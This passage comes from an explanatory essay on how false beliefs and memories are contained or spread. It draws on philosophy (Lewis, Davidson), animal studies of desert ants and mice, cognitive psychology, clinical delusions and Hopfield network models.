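2. The nearby railway runs roughly north–south.
3. The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

He used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. If the first and third beliefs are true, the railway lies within 40 degrees of east–west and so at least 50 degrees from north–south, which contradicts the second belief.

Lewis didn't go on to believe everything. He thought that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, which came into use in different situations:

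| Fragment | Beliefs in it | What follows from them |
|---|---|---|
| First | Street east–west, street and railway parallel | The railway lies within 40 degrees of east–west |
| Second | Railway north–south, street and railway parallel | The street lies within 40 degrees of north–south |

Each fragment is consistent. On Lewis's account, a person believes whatever at least one fragment implies, so he believed each of the three statements. But he didn't believe all three together, because no fragment contained them all.

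This differs from Belnap's remedy, which weakens the rules of inference everywhere. Lewis suspected that people could use full classical logic, including the disjunctive syllogism, within a fragment. But they can't safely combine premises from different fragments, and even the step from "A" and "B" to "A and B" may fail. His fragments are more like Rescher and Manor's consistent subsets, except that nobody has to compute them, because they come from the way a person stores or uses the beliefs.

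Lewis adds that fragments limit the harm from errors that leave a person's beliefs consistent. A boundary between fragments doesn't need a contradiction to take effect, unlike most of the logical remedies. If Maria's belief about Tom comes to mind only when she thinks about office desks, it won't affect her plans for the client, whether or not it contradicts anything.

Other philosophers reached the idea of fragmentation from different problems. Robert Stalnaker treats a state of belief as the set of possible situations it leaves open. No situation makes a contradiction true, so a single state containing a contradiction would leave no situation open, and the person would count as believing everything. He therefore allows a person several states of belief. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that predicting someone's behaviour requires listing their information and also saying for which purposes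 it is available.

According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, these philosophers treat fragmentation as a useful way to model belief and don't commit themselves on how the mind stores it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the mind actually stores beliefs in fragments. Each fragment has a heading, usually the place where the person learned its contents, and a search stops once it finds a matching heading. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café should therefore recall it more easily after a reminder of the café. Several fragments can also hold copies of the same belief.

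Much of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from experiments in which people continue to rely on a false claim after accepting its correction. They also cite Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that someone whose beliefs formed a single web would use everything relevant the first time, so a second guess could only add error.

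The experiment is evidence that people don't use all their information in the same way on every occasion, but it doesn't show that they have separate stores. Even with a single store, people may retrieve information a little differently each time. Their guesses would then contain random error, which averaging reduces. When the random errors of two guesses are independent and equally large, the average has half the variance of either guess.

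### What fragmentation costs

Containment of this kind makes people fail to use what they know. Many English speakers struggle to name an English word that ends in "mt", although they would agree at once that "dreamt" is one. They can use the information to check an answer but not to find one. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, takes cases like this as a main reason to prefer fragmented models. Such failures also put people at a disadvantage. Someone may know that Monday is a public holiday and that the bank closes on public holidays, and still walk to the bank on Monday.

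A correction may also reach only one fragment. Maria might hear at a party that Tom never left, remember the conversation, and on Monday still plan a meeting without him. This is especially likely, on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, if she was distracted when she heard it, because she would then store the correction in a new fragment and leave the old belief unchanged.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum use the number of copies of a belief to explain how hard it is to change. If all beliefs formed a single web, logic and arithmetic would be the most protected, since giving up a rule of arithmetic would require endless other changes. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people will accept on an expert's word that two and two needn't make four in some unusual algebra, while hardly any evidence will convince them that they are stupid or wicked. They explain this by saying that people have copies of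 flattering beliefs about themselves in practically every fragment. Many of these beliefs are false, and if the explanation is right, fragmentation does not contain them. Someone who overrates their own judgement will carry that error into nearly everything they think about.

Fragmentation also makes errors harder to notice. The separation between Lewis's beliefs protected him from the consequences of the contradiction, but it also made him less likely to think about the street and the railway together, which was the only way he could have noticed it. An error would spread through the mind along largely the same connections that would bring evidence against it.

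Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that when two conflicting fragments become active together, the mind merges them and deletes or sets aside the weaker belief, though they call this speculative. That wouldn't have been enough to correct Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway. He came to believe that both run roughly northeast–southwest, so his first two beliefs were each wrong by about 45 degrees, and dropping the weaker one would have left the other in place.

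### How a web theorist can reply

In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004), Davidson himself describes the mind as containing several semi-independent structures of interlocking beliefs and desires. He uses this division to explain how a person can accept each of two contradictory propositions separately without accepting the contradiction. So a web theorist can allow for Lewis's example of the street and railway by saying that a person has a few webs of belief, each tightly connected.

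Philosophers dispute Davidson's division of the mind. *Davidson on rationality and irrationality* (1999) argues that it is inconsistent with his own view that a belief's identity depends on its place among a person's other beliefs. John Heil thinks the division is unnecessary. In one of his examples, Wayne insults a student against his better judgement, and Heil believes this can be explained without splitting Wayne's mind into parts. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends the division against Heil.

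Another reply is that each person has a single web of beliefs but searches it badly. Maria's beliefs are all connected, but she is tired, and the correction doesn't come to mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum concede that they see no important difference between two stores that a person can use only one at a time and a single store of which the person can reach only half. They also concede that they have no idea how to tell poor storage from poor search.

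Maria's false belief stays out of her other plans under both theories, so the choice between them matters less than it seems to for how far an error spreads. The theories differ over what should happen when she has plenty of time and a good reminder. If her beliefs form a web that she searches poorly, she should then recover, but if they are stored in fragments, a separate copy of the false belief could survive until something activates its fragment. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum also let reminders activate and merge fragments, which brings the predictions closer together. They suspect that the truth lies between the web and their own theory.

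### Cheap errors

Many false beliefs would do little harm even if nothing stopped them from spreading, because people rarely act on them. The harm from a false belief is roughly the number of times someone relies on it multiplied by the average harm each time. For example, a person who believes for fifty years that Sydney is the capital of Australia may get two quiz questions wrong as a result.

Finding and correcting errors also takes effort and can introduce new ones. Cherniak reports that some pocket calculators of his day contained serious errors, including a square-root function that was sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. He thought it reasonable to go on using calculators, since people can be fairly sure that the bad cases are rare or easy to recognise. In software, he adds, corrections tend to contain more mistakes than the original code. But he also points out that deciding which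 errors to tolerate requires knowing which cases will come up. A city-dweller's belief that death caps are edible does her no harm until she moves to the country and starts picking mushrooms.

Sometimes an error does much less harm than the opposite error would. Suppose an animal hears rustles in the grass, and one in a hundred is a snake. Running away takes 1 unit of effort, and staying when there is a snake does as much harm as losing 1,000 units. Over a hundred rustles, an animal that always runs loses 100 units and an animal that never runs loses 1,000. So an animal is far better off falsely believing that every rustle is a snake than falsely believing that none is.

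But it does no better than an animal with accurate beliefs. Running is worthwhile whenever the probability of a snake is above 1 in 1,000, so an animal that correctly puts it at 1 in 100 will also run every time. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett made this kind of objection in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), where they asked whether natural selection has ever favoured false beliefs for their own benefits. They argued that when one kind of error does more harm than the other, selection favours cautious behaviour, which doesn't require a false belief. The only good candidates they found were positive illusions, such as people's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects, which may improve health or effort.

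Critics objected from both sides. Martie Haselton and David Buss, who had developed the theory of unequal costs, argued that it can explain biased beliefs as well as biased actions. Carol Dweck doubted that people need built-in false beliefs to motivate them, and Owen Flanagan argued that some positive illusions are closer to a "can do" attitude than to a false belief.

A useful false belief needs to be contained as much as a harmful one, because it is useful only for particular decisions. An animal that takes every rustle for a snake runs when there is one, but if it also used that belief to decide where to feed, it might abandon the best field in the area.

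### Can someone be wrong about nearly everything?

Davidson argued that if a person is wrong enough about a thing, their beliefs are no longer about it. In *Truly Part of You*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes an example to him, by way of a newspaper article by Richard Rorty. Someone who thinks that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds as adults has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. Davidson gives a similar example in *Thought and Talk* (1975). If some ancient people believed that the earth was flat, and shared none of our beliefs about its place among the planets, he doubts that they were clearly thinking about the earth.

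The argument starts from the problem of interpreting a stranger's language. The interpreter knows only which sentences the stranger accepts in which circumstances, and has to work out both what the sentences mean and what the stranger believes. If the stranger says "beaver" only about large white desert animals, the word might mean beaver and the stranger might be wrong every time, or it might mean some other animal and the stranger might be right. Unless interpreters generally prefer the second kind of explanation, they can make any word mean anything by supposing enough error. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* summarises Davidson as concluding that any behaviour we can recognise as language must involve sentences that are mostly true.

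Interpreters can still ascribe false beliefs. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter tries to make the speaker both mostly right and mostly rational, and that these aims can conflict. Sometimes the only way to make sense of what someone does is to ascribe a false belief. If Maria gives away Tom's desk while he still works there, the sensible explanation is that she thinks he has left.

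The limit is also hard to state as a proportion. The person with the strange ideas about beavers presumably has many trivial beliefs about them too, such as that they are animals and that they are larger than ants. There is no obvious way to count such beliefs, or to say whether most of them are true.

Saul Kripke gave a reason to doubt the limit in the beaver case. He argued that a name can refer to something through a chain of use that leads back to it, even if the speaker describes it wrongly. A child who has heard only three things about beavers, all false, can still ask a zookeeper where the beavers are and end up in front of one. It seems natural to say the child was wrong about beavers, since the visit shows what the mistake was.

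Davidson's limit thus mainly affects how we describe a reasoner. Whether we say the child has false beliefs about beavers or no beliefs about them at all, the child will give the same wrong answers and look for beavers in the same wrong places. The limit also doesn't restrict how much harm a single error can do, since one false belief about a mushroom can kill someone whose other beliefs are nearly all true.

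Seeing a beaver can correct a person's false beliefs about beavers only if they recognise it as one. That takes some true beliefs about beavers, or a companion who has them. Someone who thinks beavers are white and weigh 300 pounds can watch one gnaw through a tree and see no reason to change their mind, because they don't realise it is a beaver.

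## What happens when a person's or an animal's memory is wrong?

A desert ant that misremembers the distance to its nest is better off than the person who doesn't recognise a beaver, because the ant recognises its nest when it gets there.

### Ants with the wrong distance home

Ants of the species *Cataglyphis fortis* forage on the salt pans of North Africa. Their outward trips wind for a hundred metres or more, but they run home in a straight line. They do this by path integration, in which an ant takes its direction from the sun and polarised skylight, measures how far it walks in each direction, and keeps updating its estimate of the direction and distance home.

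Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether the ants measure distance by their strides. They trained ants to walk along a metal channel from the nest to a feeder 10 metres away. At the feeder they caught the ants and changed the length of their legs, either gluing on pig bristles as stilts or cutting the legs down to stumps. They then released each ant, with a piece of food to carry home, in a parallel channel that was 24 metres long and contained no nest. An ant that has taken N strides of length s to cover a distance D should take N strides on the way back too, so with a new stride length s′ it should walk

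$$N s' = D\,\frac{s'}{s}$$

before it starts to look for the nest. Each group had 25 ants, and the distances below are the medians at which they searched:

| Legs | Changed at the feeder | Already changed on the outward trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m (never changed) | |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The right-hand column comes from a second test, after the ants had returned to the nest and walked out to the feeder again on their altered legs. Their error disappeared because they now walked out and back with the same stride.

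The ants' memory was accurate when they formed it but became wrong when the researchers changed the length of their legs, much as a bridge record becomes wrong when the bridge closes. The ants otherwise behaved normally. They held on to their food, ran in the right direction, kept their usual gait and switched from running to searching once they had, by their own measure, gone far enough. Ants on stilts and stumps also kept foraging successfully for many days.

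Stride length doesn't explain the whole error. Based on film of ants walking on altered legs, stilts should have lengthened the run by about 32% and stumps should have shortened it by about 28%, but the actual figures were 50% and 44%. *Two distance memories in desert ants* explains that the ants also gauge distance by how fast the ground moves past their eyes. An ant on stumps has its eyes closer to the ground, so the ground seems to pass faster and both gauges overstate the distance it has walked. Engineers call this a common-cause error, a single mistake that several supposedly independent sources share. The visual effect probably contributed little here, because the channel was a featureless grey, but it shows why a second measurement doesn't help when the same change upsets both.

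Outside the laboratory, an ant that doesn't find its nest begins a spiralling search. *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant* (Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf, 2020) compared this search in two species. In 1981, Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan described how the ant walks loops of increasing size and keeps returning to the place where it began. It spends most of its time where the nest is most likely to be, without ruling anywhere out. In the channel, the densest part of the search by ants on stilts ran from roughly 11 to 19 metres, so they would have needed some wider loops to reach a nest at 10 metres, and the extra time this takes is dangerous on hot sand.

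Landmarks can shorten the search, because an ant that recognizes one knows where it is regardless of how many strides it has taken. Desert ants remember large features on the skyline, and *Visual and tactile learning of ground structures in desert ants* (Seidl and Wehner, 2006) examines whether they can also use structures on the ground, by sight or by touch. The error showed so clearly in the grey channel because the channel had no landmarks.

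### Mice afraid of a harmless box

The ants' error came from a change in their bodies, but Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, put a false memory directly into the brains of mice. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that animals need to remember places and events. The researchers used mice in which active cells in the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, produce a light-sensitive protein unless the mice eat food containing a drug that blocks the process.

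They took the mice off the drug and let them explore a harmless box, A, which labelled the cells that were active there. The next day, back on the drug, the mice received electric shocks to the feet in a different box, B, while light from an implanted fibre reactivated the cells from box A. Afterwards the researchers measured how much the mice froze, which is what frightened mice do:

| Box | What had happened there | Freezing afterwards |
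|---|---|---|
| A | Exploration, no shocks | More than in control mice |
| B | Real shocks | Less than in control mice |
| C | Nothing unpleasant | Background level |
| D | Nothing, new to the mice | Background level, but about 25% of the time when the light was on |

The first comparison used 8 mice with the light-sensitive protein and 6 without it. A repeat used 11 with the protein and 12 without it, plus 9 that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. Only the mice with both the protein and the light froze in A. Another 8 mice also acted on the memory. When they could move freely between two chambers, they avoided the one that the researchers had linked to the shocks in this way, although they had never been shocked there.

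The false fear did not spread to box C. A likely reason, according to Ramirez and colleagues, is that boxes A and C had activated groups of cells in the dentate gyrus that overlapped no more than chance would predict. They got no false memory when they tried the same procedure in a neighbouring region, CA1, where the overlap was about 30%.

But the mice's true memory of the shocks in box B was weaker than that of the controls. Whether B is dangerous doesn't depend on whether A is, so this looks like damage beyond the false memory itself. The light, rather than the false memory, may have caused it, because the light was on during the shocks and may have made it harder for the mice to take in where they were. The study tested only fear and avoidance, so it doesn't show whether the mice would have been worse at learning a maze or finding food.

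### Childhood theories under adult knowledge

People form many false memories in everyday life. Young children commonly think that the sun goes round the earth and that plants aren't alive, and school seems to replace these ideas. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 American college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could. Childhood intuition and science agree on half of the statements ("the moon revolves around the Earth") and disagree on the other half ("the sun revolves around the Earth").

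In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), Shtulman and Valcarcel tested 150 students on statements from ten subjects, including fractions and evolution. On average, the students got 84% right when intuition and science agreed and 63% right when they conflicted. They also took about a third of a second longer over the conflicting statements. Some students had probably never learned the science, especially in evolution and mechanics, where they did no better than guessing on the conflicting statements. But ignorance can't explain why students were slower on conflicting statements even when they answered correctly, which held clearly in nine of the ten subjects.

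Seven minutes of teaching can correct much of people's inaccuracy on counterintuitive scientific statements, but they still answer these more slowly than intuitive ones. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) gave 138 students a lesson on either life or matter that also refuted common mistakes. In the subject they had just studied, the students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap in accuracy between these and intuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. They still took about a tenth of a second longer to answer the counterintuitive statements. That delay shrank a little after the lesson, but it shrank as much in the subject they hadn't studied, so practice at the task is the likelier cause.

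Shtulman and his colleagues conclude that the old theory survives and that people have to suppress it each time. But part of the delay may occur because some items, such as coral, are untypical living things. People also take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which doesn't imply that they once had a theory on which penguins weren't birds. This explanation works less well for patients with Alzheimer's disease, who, as Shtulman and Young note, fall back on childhood answers even when they have plenty of time. Their return to those answers suggests that science lessons hadn't erased them.

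When people hold both a false intuitive theory and a true scientific one, the two seem to become available together and compete, rather than the false one coming first and then being overruled. Feeney and Travers (2018), in *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially*, tracked people's mouse movements as they answered 200 questions and found no sign that the intuitive theory influenced them earlier than the scientific one. People usually answer according to the true theory, though the false one slows them by a fraction of a second.

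### Moses and the ark

When asked how many of each animal Moses took aboard the ark, most people say "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. In the original study, according to an article in The Conversation, 80% of participants missed the mistake and later named Noah correctly when asked who took the animals. This happened even though the experimenters had warned them that some questions would contain errors and had given them an example.

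When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. The error here is in the question, but the illusion is relevant to false memories because it shows how little of their knowledge people use to answer an ordinary question. "Moses" is close enough to what they remember about the ark that they don't check the name. Someone who had wrongly learned that the ark was Moses's would give the same answer, so the error would make no difference.

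Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 people 20 questions each, half of them distorted in this way. People first answered within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answered again with no time limit. On the sound questions, 92% of their second answers were right. On the distorted ones, they noticed the problem 20.4% of the time at first and still only 35.9% after thinking it over. When they missed the error, they were less confident in their answers than on sound questions, even when they had to hurry, which suggests that they had registered a mismatch without identifying it.

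Ignorance explains little of the Moses illusion, in which people fail to notice a false detail in a question. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, found the illusion across four experiments with 914 people. In one experiment it occurred on 54% of trials, and on 52% after they excluded people who failed a test of the relevant fact. Expertise reduces the illusion but doesn't eliminate it. Cantor and Marsh (2017) found that graduate students in biology and history caught more of the errors in their own field but still missed some.

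A missed error can also do lasting harm. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people who overlooked the false names remembered the facts less well afterwards. The habit of not checking keeps many false memories from having any effect, but it also allows new ones to form.

### Corrections that only half work

People sometimes keep using a claim in their reasoning after being told it is false. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert tested this in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). People read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still brought up the paint and gas when asked, for example, what had caused the explosions. They did so less if another message supplied a different cause, such as arson.

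Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and it is Bendaña and Mandelbaum's main evidence for fragmentation. One explanation is that the reader never connects the correction to the original claim. Another is that the reader stores both properly, but a question about explosions brings the gas cylinders to mind more readily than the empty closet. People may also prefer a discredited explanation to having none, which would explain why offering an alternative cause helps.

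Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that misinformation still has an effect after it is corrected, but their estimates of the effect's size differ widely. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Sally Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, estimated the effect at between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, using 52 samples with a similar total number of people. Those samples came from only eight research reports, so a few laboratories' materials may have strongly influenced the result. The smaller estimate seems the safer guide to misinformation in general, though an average near zero can include cases where correction fails badly. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source or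 had been repeated.

Some of this persistence may be reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks it 90% likely that the closet held gas, so the odds are 9 to 1. The correction comes from the warehouse owner, who would say "empty" with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were a cover-up. By Bayes's rule the odds become

$$9\times\frac{0.3}{0.9}=3$$

and the reader should still think gas 75% likely. Saoirse Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Madsen made an argument of this kind in *The Rational Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020). It doesn't cover people who fully accept the correction and then reason from the old claim anyway.

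The experiments provide almost no evidence about broad impairment, because their questions are about the fire, and the causes of a fire depend on what was in the closet. Nobody expects these readers to do worse at arithmetic, but this doesn't seem to have been tested.

### Delusions that stay put and delusions that grow

Clinicians have described people who hold on to one false belief against nearly all evidence. In the Capgras delusion, a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Michael Alexander, Donald Stuss and Frank Benson (1979) described a 44-year-old man who, after a severe head injury, believed that a second, almost identical family had replaced his wife and five children. He agreed that the story was hard to believe and said he wouldn't have believed it from anyone else. He lived on good terms with the new wife and was grateful to the first for finding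 a substitute. He apparently drew hardly any of the conclusions one would expect from a man whose family had vanished.

G. Blount reported in 1986 that another man with Capgras delusion decided his stepfather was a robot and decapitated him to look for batteries and microfilm. He had the same kind of false belief as the man with two families, but he added details to it and acted on them.

A person can develop an elaborate delusion and remain competent. Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge, believed that God was acting on him through rays and turning him into a woman, and he built a cosmology around this belief. He also argued his own case for release from the asylum, and in 1902 a court in Dresden found him able to manage his affairs.

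Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon and Ryan McKay argue in *Delusional Belief* (2011) that delusions arise from two factors. The first is an abnormal experience. Familiar faces normally produce a slight emotional response, detectable as sweating, and Hadyn Ellis, Andrew Young and colleagues (1997) found it missing in five patients with Capgras delusion. A man whose wife looks right but feels like a stranger might well suspect an impostor. But some patients with damage to the frontal lobes lack the same response and have no delusion, so the theory includes a second factor, a failure to reject the idea. The theory implies that the number of delusions in a patient with this second factor depends on how many abnormal experiences the patient has.

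If the ability to reject bad ideas is damaged, though, it is puzzling that someone like Alexander's patient doesn't accept other absurdities. Defenders can reply that the damage is partial, so the patient accepts only an idea supported by a strong and constant experience. That is plausible but hard to test, because the strength of the experience has no independent measure.

Philip Corlett, Paul Fletcher and others have developed a rival theory based on learning. The brain compares what happens with what it expected and learns from the difference. If it signals surprise when nothing surprising has happened, ordinary events seem significant and in need of explanation. This explains well why some delusions grow, because the false signals keep arriving and each one has to be fitted into the delusion. It explains less well why a delusion would stay fixed on one man's wife for years.

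Neither theory directly explains why some patients act on their delusions. Simon Wessely, Alec Buchanan and colleagues (1993) interviewed 83 people with delusions on admission to hospital, and at least half reported having acted on them, though rarely with violence. People were more likely to have acted if they had looked for evidence for the belief and if it made them sad, frightened or anxious. Alexander's patient, who was grateful, fits this pattern. But people may look for evidence after acting on a belief, so the direction of causation is uncertain.

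General reasoning may survive well in people with delusions. Roisin Kemp and colleagues (1997) gave logic problems to 16 patients with delusions and 16 healthy people, and found only small differences between the groups. However, they had chosen fairly intelligent patients, and a moderate difference can go undetected in groups of 16.

Most of the evidence on circumscribed delusions is weaker than this, because it consists of single cases, and doctors publish the ones that are strange or violent. Hans Förstl and colleagues (1991) reviewed 260 published cases of Capgras and similar delusions and found that 18% involved physical violence, but that is a share of published cases, not of all patients. A doctor who calls a delusion circumscribed has also usually observed the patient for a limited time in a clinic, where many consequences would never come up. Single cases have no matched control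 either. Alexander's patient, for example, had serious brain damage, so any other difficulty he had might have come from the injury rather than the belief.

### When the world can correct an error

The mice in box D were calm until the researchers switched on the light, and then they froze, even though box D had no connection with A or B. Their false fear stayed local because few things brought the memory to mind. Once something did, nothing prevented the fear from affecting their behaviour elsewhere. This containment depends on the surroundings as much as on the animal, so a mouse that lived in box A would get no protection from it.

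An ant on stilts discovers its error because the error leads it to a place where it expects the nest but doesn't find it. False fears, by contrast, tend to keep animals away from evidence that the fear is wrong. The mice that avoided the harmless chamber spent less time in the one place where they could have learned that it was safe. Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne showed in 1953 that such errors can last a long time. They trained dogs to jump a barrier at a signal to escape a strong shock, then turned the shock off. The dogs kept jumping for 200 trials, and because they always jumped in time, they never learned that the shock was off.

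Observation doesn't correct a false belief if things would look the same were the belief true. The man with two families saw his wife every day, but a perfect impostor would look and behave just as she did. In terms of Bayes's rule, each observation is about as probable under the false belief as under the true one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Similarly, the sun appears to cross the sky in the same way whether it moves or the earth does, so children learn which one moves from teachers rather than from watching more sunsets.

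A wrong memory can determine which evidence an animal uses. Cornelia Buehlmann, Bill Hansson and Markus Knaden found in 2012 that desert ants follow the smell of a nest upwind only when path integration puts them near home. An ant that wrongly places itself far from home will run through the smell of its own nest without following it. Ignoring nest smells when far from home normally protects ants, because those that follow the smell of another colony's nest may go in, and the residents kill them.

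## Do memories spread over many connections limit the damage of an error?

In distributed storage, each memory depends on many connections, each of which contributes to many memories. Ramirez and colleagues gave mice a false memory by reactivating a scattered group of cells. No single cell held that memory, so losing one shouldn't matter much.

The standard model is the one John Hopfield described in 1982, which Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) review in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*. It has N units, each either +1 (firing) or −1 (silent), and every unit has a connection to every other. A memory is a pattern of plus and minus ones. To store P patterns, set the weight of the connection between units i and j to

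$$J_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}$$

where ξ with the indices i and μ is the value of unit i in pattern μ. Each pattern in which the two units agree adds 1/N to the weight, and each pattern in which they disagree subtracts 1/N.

To recall a memory, start the network in some state, the cue, and update its units one at a time in random order:

$$x_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

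Each unit adds up the signals from the others and takes the sign of the total. Hopfield showed that a quantity he called energy, −½ΣxᵢJᵢⱼxⱼ, never rises during this process, so the network must eventually settle.

### Two patterns in eight units

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
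| Cue | + | + | **−** | + | − | − | − | − |

Patterns A and B agree on four units and disagree on four, which makes them orthogonal. Both contribute to all 28 connections. Unit 3 agrees with unit 4 in both patterns, so that connection has a weight of 2/8, or 0.25. Unit 3 disagrees with units 5 and 6 in both, so those weights are −0.25. The two patterns' contributions cancel on its connections to the other four units, so those weights are zero.

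The cue is pattern A with unit 3 reversed. When unit 3 comes up for updating, it receives

$$0.25\times(+1)+(-0.25)\times(-1)+(-0.25)\times(-1)=0.75$$

The total is positive, so unit 3 switches to +1 and the network has recovered A. The other seven units already have totals of the right sign, so they don't change. The energy falls from −1.5 to −3.

The network also tolerates damage to its connections. If someone cuts the connection between units 3 and 4, unit 3 still receives 0.5 and switches to +1.

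A network this small can't reliably correct two wrong units. If the cue is A with units 1 and 2 reversed, it is equally close to A and to the mirror image of B, which was never stored. The order of the updates then determines where the network settles. Yampolskaya and Mehta note that larger networks can also settle in mixtures of several stored patterns, so a network can "recall" something false even when every stored pattern is true.

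### The same network with a false pattern

Suppose unit 3 records whether a bridge is open (+1) or closed (−1), and the bridge was closed when someone stored A. Pattern A is then a content error. The weights are the same as before, because the storage rule uses only the pattern.

Given A with unit 1 reversed, the network restores all eight stored values, including the false one. It also corrupts the true pattern, in which unit 3 is −1. That pattern is identical to the cue in the table, so unit 3 again receives 0.75 and switches to "open", through the same calculation that repaired a damaged memory. The false pattern has a lower energy (−3) than the true one (−1.5) because energy measures how well a state fits what someone stored.

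Pattern B remains stable despite the false pattern. Every extra pattern interferes a little with the others, but when the patterns are random, a false one interferes no more than a true one. Tian and Rizoiu's controls gave similar evidence for language models, where most of the drop in examination score came from further training rather than from the falsehoods.

Adding the true version as a third pattern cancels the false one at unit 3 rather than replacing it, so the unit's total of −0.125 comes only from pattern B. That total gives the right answer by coincidence, since B has nothing to do with the bridge. A proper correction subtracts the false version before adding the true one, which changes all seven connections to unit 3 and requires knowing exactly what the false pattern was.

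So distributed storage protects against noisy cues and medium faults, but it protects a content error just as well.

### How much damage, and how many patterns

For large networks with random patterns, Yampolskaya and Mehta compare the signal from the stored pattern with the interference from all the others. If the signal has size 1, the interference is typically about √(P/N), where P is the number of patterns and N the number of units. With 1,000 units and 20 patterns, that is 0.14, so the signal is about 7 times as strong. Cutting half the connections at random halves the signal but reduces the interference only by a factor of √2, so the ratio falls to 5. Cutting 80% reduces it to about 3.2. At that ratio, interference would initially reverse fewer than one unit in 1,000. Engineers call this gradual decline in performance as damage accumulates "graceful degradation".

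The network fails much more abruptly when it is overloaded. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in the 1980s that a large network can hold about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or 138 patterns in 1,000 units. Just below that limit, recall is still about 98% accurate. Just above it, errors in some units cause errors in others, and the network loses nearly all its patterns, old and new. Newer versions of the model have a sharper update rule and a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of units, but they too pull a cue towards whatever pattern is stored.

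### A reading network with brain damage

Some brain injuries cause deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people may read "river" aloud as "ocean". *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) points out that nearly all known patients also confuse words that look alike. This is puzzling because the first kind of error suggests damage to meanings, while the second suggests damage to letter recognition.

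Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice offered an explanation in *Lesioning an Attractor Network* (1991). They trained a network to go from the spelling of 40 short words to their meanings, represented by 68 features. Extra units sent signals back to the meaning units, so that a roughly correct meaning would settle into the exact one, much as a Hopfield network settles into a stored pattern. They then removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights, in different parts of the network. Wherever the damage was, the network made both semantic and visual errors, as the patients do.

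In their explanation, a word's spelling sets the network's starting point in a space of possible meanings, and the network then moves to the nearest stable meaning. Words with similar spellings, such as "cat" and "cot", tend to have nearby starting points. Damage shifts the boundaries between the regions that lead to each meaning, so the network can give a word the meaning of another that looks like it or means something similar. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* adds that healthy people make the same mixture of errors when printed words are hard to see, as does the network when its input is degraded.

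With a vocabulary of 40 words and hand-picked features, the network can't reproduce a patient's reading in detail, and its errors match the patient's more in kind than in frequency. But the experiment shows that damage to the network can produce a definite wrong answer. The settling process that repairs a slightly blurred signal also turns a badly blurred one into a wrong word, where a simpler machine might give no answer.

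### Losing knowledge without gaining falsehoods

In semantic dementia, parts of the temporal lobes waste away and people gradually forget what words mean and what things are. Early on, they can usually still do arithmetic, find their way around and remember recent events. John Hodges, Naida Graham and Karalyn Patterson (1995) asked a patient, J.L., to name the same pictures every six months. He called an ostrich a "swan", then a "bird", then a "cat" and finally an "animal".

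Patients usually lose details first and keep facts that apply to many things the longest. This fits distributed storage, because more memories support a fact about nearly all animals than a fact about ostriches. Patients often fill the gaps with what is typical, and some have drawn ducks with four legs.

These false answers don't come from a false memory of the particular thing. Someone who wrongly believes that ostriches can fly gives a precise wrong answer to one question but may know everything else about ostriches. J.L. lost most of what distinguishes an ostrich from other animals, so he would fail many questions about it without holding a settled wrong belief about any of them.

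A lost fact should also be easier to correct than a false belief, at least in a healthy reasoner. Someone who is 99% sure of a falsehood will still be about 91% sure of it after an observation that favours the truth ten to one. Someone who has forgotten the fact and considers ten answers equally likely will go from 10% to 53% sure of the right one after the same observation. People with semantic dementia get little benefit from this, because the brain tissue that would store the relearned fact is wasting away.

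### New learning that destroys old

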